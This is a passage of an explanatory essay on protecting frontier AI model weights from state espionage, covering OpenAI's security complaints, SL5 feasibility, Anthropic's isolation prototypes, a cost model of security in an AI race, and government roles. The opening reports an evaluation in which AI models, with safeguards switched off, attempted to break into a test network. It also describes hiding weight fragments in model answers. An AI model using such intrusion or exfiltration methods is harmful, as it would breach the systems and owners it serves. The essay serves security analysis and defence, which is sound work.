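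A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test doesn't show that these models could break into an AI lab, but it does mean that a lab shouldn't rely on a review from before they existed.

### The complaints inside OpenAI

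The employees who had warned OpenAI's management about security since before ChatGPT gave specific examples. Five people told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined attacker might find it. Three said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had made them less secure.

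In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system that year.

OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. It also points to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. OpenAI may therefore have at least partly fixed the problems the critics describe. But Hacktron AI's break-in happened in July 2026, almost two years after Stuckey arrived.

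The company's own actions suggest that it saw a serious gap. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of securing its internal systems, and he moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people worked on hundreds of systems. They built tools that investigate reported flaws automatically, find out who is responsible for each one, and test the fix after installation. After Reuters asked about the complaints, OpenAI announced plans for another security sprint.

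These numbers measure effort, not results. A better measure would be how often hired hackers reach the weights before and after the sprint, and how long OpenAI takes to notice them. A company could give such figures to an independent reviewer without publishing details that would help an attacker.

### Can an AI company stop a top-priority state operation?

Sceptics point out that a company with millions of users has to keep its models connected to the internet. It also has thousands of employees and suppliers, and changes its software every day. The strictest controls would require new buildings and isolated networks, and some sceptics think this could interrupt the training of new models for months or years. RAND's 2024 conclusion about internet-connected systems supports the sceptics' view of services that are open to the public.

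Optimists answer that SL5 is possible if the work starts now, as the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 assumes.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Neither the SL5 Task Force's isolated network nor RAND's restricted data centres would protect a chatbot that millions of people use. A lab could apply SL5 to its most capable unreleased models and accept weaker protection for the public ones, whose abilities competitors can partly copy anyway. The two sides would then mainly disagree about how long SL5 would take to implement and how much it would slow research.

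Anthropic has begun to test this. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It also postponed the first phase of the work from May to the end of September to concentrate on more general security improvements.

By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running real work on them to measure how much productivity it lost. It had not focused on equally strong physical security. It plans to put some systems that run models into isolated environments soon, but it hasn't published an estimate of the lost productivity.

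A second project checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic mainly wants this to detect tampering with its models' output. The check might also catch a thief who hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers, because the altered answers would not match what the model should have produced.

Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its target date of 1 July 2027 for the more general security improvements. In October it added the physical security of data centres to these improvements, because it is building more data centres of its own.

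Adding such security later may be difficult. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. A lab that expects to need SL5 in 2029 should include it in the plans for buildings it starts now.

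### What security costs in a race

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and strict security would slow its research by 20% for a year and a half. The lab would lose 3.6 months of progress, cutting its lead to 2.4 months. Without strict security, it would keep the full six months unless the rival stole everything at the end of that period, which would erase the lead. If only the lead over that rival matters and the controls are certain to prevent the theft, they are worthwhile only if the chance of theft without them is above 60%.

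The controls are much easier to justify if they cover only part of the work. If they slow down a quarter of the research, the lab loses about 0.9 months, and the controls are worth adopting once the chance of theft is above 15%. This is a good reason to isolate the most valuable models and the few teams that need them, without applying the controls to other researchers.

Competitors at home complicate the calculation. If another American lab is two months behind and doesn't adopt the controls, it will be 1.6 months ahead once the controls have slowed the careful lab by 3.6 months. The whole country benefits if the foreign rival gets nothing, but the careful lab alone loses customers and staff to the competitor. OpenAI's critics describe this pressure, which can affect even a company whose managers take espionage seriously.

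### What only governments can provide

Others think companies can't solve this problem without the government, however much they spend. Companies lack the government's classified records and warnings, and they can't threaten a foreign state with sanctions or retaliation. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement on the subject, suggested that AI labs should cooperate with the government, as banks and other critical infrastructure companies already do.

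But government help doesn't guarantee safety. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people. An agency that vetted AI researchers would create the same kind of files. Closer ties could also make it easier for a lab's own government to pressure it. The case for government help is strongest for vetting, warnings and deterrence, which companies can't provide themselves, and weaker for everyday tasks such as closing old accounts.

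Some proposals would give governments and the public better information about thefts. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts such a theft only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copies a model might cause neither for years, so a duty to report should follow Anthropic's definition. Reports could stay confidential at first, which would give investigators time and make companies less reluctant to come forward.

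Anthropic also intends to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could help with security if some were espionage specialists with permission to attempt break-ins. They should test each company against the same grade of attacker and tell its board and the government whether the break-ins succeeded. The results would be much more informative than a company's assessment of its own controls.

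Governments could also set minimum security levels for all frontier developers, so that no American lab would fall behind another by being more careful. This would work best for new data centres, where the government can attach conditions to permits and contracts before construction starts. The government could also share the cost of SL5 by paying for things every lab needs, such as specialised chips and a vetting service.

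A national rule would not slow developers abroad, so the country would still lose some of its lead. In the example above, it would lose 3.6 months if the controls covered all research and 0.9 months if they covered a quarter of it. A regulator should therefore start with the few systems that hold the most capable models, and extend the rule only if tests show that spies can get what they want from other systems.
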